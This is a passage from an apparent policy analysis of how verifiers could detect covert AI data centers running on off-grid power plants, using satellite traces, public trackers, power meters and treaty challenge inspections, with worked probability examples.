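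A company avoiding a regulator gains more from leaving the grid. The regulator then has to ask pipeline companies, fuel suppliers and generator lessors instead of one utility, and it may not know which ones to ask.

If a state is hiding a project from other states, burning fuel on site may make the project easier to detect than using the grid would. A grid-connected data center has no exhaust plume from its main power supply, while an off-grid gas plant adds turbines, hot stacks and CO2 that satellites can observe. This doesn't apply to a reactor on a naval base, which has no plume.

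### Whether other private plants provide cover

According to figures cited by Qiang and colleagues, the gas capacity being developed to directly power American data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. This growth could make a hidden site harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make off-grid power seem normal.

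Other new plants provide cover for a hidden one by raising the false alarm rate. Every new plant, including the hidden one, does create its own traces, but that objection concerns the hit rate. The hidden plant may be just as easy to photograph as before, but the photograph gives less reason for suspicion.

The more ordinary private plants an analyst can identify and rule out, the easier it is to narrow the search for a hidden one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region has 100 ordinary private plants and one hidden plant, and that the analyst can find all 101. If public trackers list 95 of the ordinary plants, the hidden plant is one of six left unexplained. If they list only 60, it is one of 41.

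A very large covert plant in the United States would therefore have little cover, because ordinary plants of that size usually appear in several trackers. A small one would be much easier to hide, because the trackers leave out most small plants. Outside the United States, far fewer data centers are planning private power, so a covert plant has fewer ordinary ones to hide among, but the public records that could explain the ordinary ones are often poorer.

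The argument about cover is convincing for sites of around 10 MW and for countries without public records, but much less so for a gigawatt site in a country whose large plants are well documented.

### Showing that a plant powers AI chips

Finding a hidden power plant does not show what it powers. The large computing site in SatVu's thermal image, for example, was a bitcoin mine.

Baker and colleagues note that tracing a power plant to all its uses can be hard because moving electricity takes less infrastructure than generating it. But an off-grid plant needs a private line to its customer. A short cable trench from a generator yard to one building, with cooling equipment of about the right capacity, would narrow the possibilities to some kind of computing.

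Distinguishing AI from other computing takes evidence about the equipment. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) classifies a data center as AI-oriented if public evidence shows AI hardware, AI workloads or purpose-built infrastructure. A site can also qualify if it resembles known AI sites in a model based on power capacity, power per rack, cooling type, use of liquid cooling, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and facility size.

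An outsider can estimate only some of these. Cooling equipment and building size are visible from above, but power per rack and PUE usually come from the operator. The study also treats facilities without evidence of AI as unlabeled, because an operator that discloses nothing may still be running AI. The same caution applies to covert sites, since an analyst should expect their operators to announce nothing.

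Better evidence would be a record of AI chips or high-speed networking equipment shipped to the address, a lease that names an AI company, or testimony from someone who worked there. A power meter inside the site could also help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that such a meter could detect training even when the operator had declared other AI work and tried to disguise the training. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it nearly doubled the computing power needed. The meter would probably need to be on the chips' side of any large batteries, which can smooth out the rhythm in the power draw before it reaches the generators.

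Identifying the user can be harder still. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines satellite images, a cooling model, regulatory filings and chip data to estimate that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google as the chips' owner and Google DeepMind as the likely user, but marks the user as speculative. A treaty inspector may need only the number of chips, while a regulator investigating a particular company also needs to know who uses them.

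The chance that a site runs AI on off-grid power is the chance that it has its own plant multiplied by the chance that such a plant supplies AI. If the analyst is 90% sure that a site has its own plant, and one in four such plants supplies AI, the result is about 22%. That may be enough to justify an inspection, but it is far too low to support an accusation.

### Acting on an uncertain finding

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for an explanation, then focus analysts and satellites on the site, and then request more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could demand that a state shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would give little protection against a hidden site, because the verifier can confirm a shutdown only at clusters it knows about.

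An on-site inspection would settle most cases. Challenge inspections let inspectors visit a site that one party suspects, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls them a critical function. The draft also expects the United States and China to keep analyzing their own evidence, which would help each government choose sites to inspect and check the inspectors' conclusions.

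Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to let inspectors in as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. But states without a covert AI site might also refuse, because they have ordinary military secrets to protect. If 90% of states with a site would refuse, and 40% of those without one would too, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of a site from 22% to only about 40%. An agreement that lets inspectors count chips without seeing other secrets would make refusal harder to excuse, and therefore better evidence.
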